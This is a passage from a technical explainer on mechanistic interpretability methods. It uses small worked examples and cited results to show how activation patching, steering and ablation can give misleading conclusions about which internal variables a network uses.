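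But the digit was still in the later activations. The experimenters detected it using sets of ten prompts that differed only in that digit, so variation in the rest of the problem couldn't obscure it. They limit their claim to the amounts of data they tested, though the last doubling of the training data improved the ordinary probe only slightly. A low probe score on varied prompts therefore doesn't rule out an effect on the output. Patching activations between two of the prompts in a set would be a natural way to look for one.

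### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Interventions can give false results too. Barez and colleagues, citing Makelov and colleagues (2024), warn that steering can work through unintended pathways. Nadaf summarises the same work as showing that steering can act through dormant pathways disconnected from where the information seems to be.

Two coordinates are enough to produce this effect. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the activation be

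h = (y, 0)

No later layer reads the first coordinate. A later layer reads the second coordinate, but that coordinate is 0 on every input, so it normally has no influence. The network gets y by another route and outputs the sign of y + 3h₂.

Suppose the current run has y = −1 and the donor has y = +1. Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes the sign of −1 + 3, which is positive. Nothing in the network reads the coordinate that contains y. The patch changes the output because it uses the difference in y to make a normally zero coordinate nonzero. The result can therefore seem to show that the network reads y from this activation when it does not.

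This is a particular risk when a method searches for the direction with the largest effect. Let e be the unit direction in which the variable moves the activation and w the unit direction that a later layer reads, with an angle θ between them. If two runs differ only in this variable, the normal change in what the later layer reads is proportional to

w·e = cos θ

Swapping the component along another unit direction v changes it in proportion to

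(w·v)(v·e)

This is largest when v lies halfway between e and w, where it equals (1 + cos θ)/2.

| Angle between e and w | Normal effect | Largest effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

The effect is entirely artificial at 90 degrees, as in the two-coordinate example. At 30 degrees the best swap exaggerates the effect only a little, and it is correct to conclude that the network uses the variable.

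We therefore shouldn't dismiss a direction just because later layers ignore part of it. The true encoding direction e usually has such a part too, and swapping along e gives exactly the normal effect. A better check is to patch the whole activation between two runs that differ only in the variable. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. If swapping along one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, some of that effect doesn't occur in normal operation.

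### When other layers make up for an ablation

An ablation can also hide a variable that the network does use. Let a and b both equal y, which is again +1 or −1, and let the output be

output = a + (1 − |a|)b

Normally |a| is 1, so the second term is 0 and the output comes entirely from a. If a researcher sets a to 0, the second term produces the output, which is still y. The ablation shows that the network can output y without a, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use a in normal operation.

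Patching gives the right answer here. If a comes from a donor with the opposite value, |a| is still 1, so the backup stays off and the output flips. One can also ablate a while holding the backup term at its value from the normal run. The output is then 0, which shows how much a contributed directly.

The base-digit networks show a simpler kind of redundancy. They were right 91.0% of the time when only layers 0 and 1 could read D's token, 73.1% when only layers 2 to 9 could, and 32.1% when no layer could. Either group of layers can supply much of the information needed for the output, so blocking one group at a time would understate their combined importance.

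### Activations the network never produces

Most interventions create activations that don't occur in normal operation, so a drop in accuracy may mean only that the later layers can't handle the unusual input. Darade and Thorat follow their ablations with patching partly because blocking a route can put a network in an unnatural state.

Steering has the same problem when the added vector is too long. Davis and colleagues scaled their vectors to half the size of the normalised activation. Much smaller vectors had little effect, and vectors more than ten times as long made the chess model produce nonsense. The most effective strength may lie in a narrow range between no effect and damage, so it is better to plot results for several strengths than to report only that one.

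Values from a real run can also disrupt the model's predictions. Davis and colleagues added the model's activation from six tokens later in the same game, scaled to the same length as the probe's vectors. The probability of legal moves fell to 55.0% on the current board and was only 62.0% on the later one. This method added the later activation to the current one instead of replacing it, as a standard patch would, so the result was a mixture of two boards.

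A true patch replaces the old activation, but it can still combine values that never occur together. In the SUBLEQ example, it could pair a decision to jump with a subtraction result of 5, which should not cause a jump. If the network then made a mistake, the contradiction could be the cause, rather than the branch decision itself.

A useful control is to patch from a donor that has the same branch decision but different numbers. If the network uses only the branch decision from that activation, its output should stay the same. Any errors would show how much the patch disturbs the network even when the variable doesn't change.
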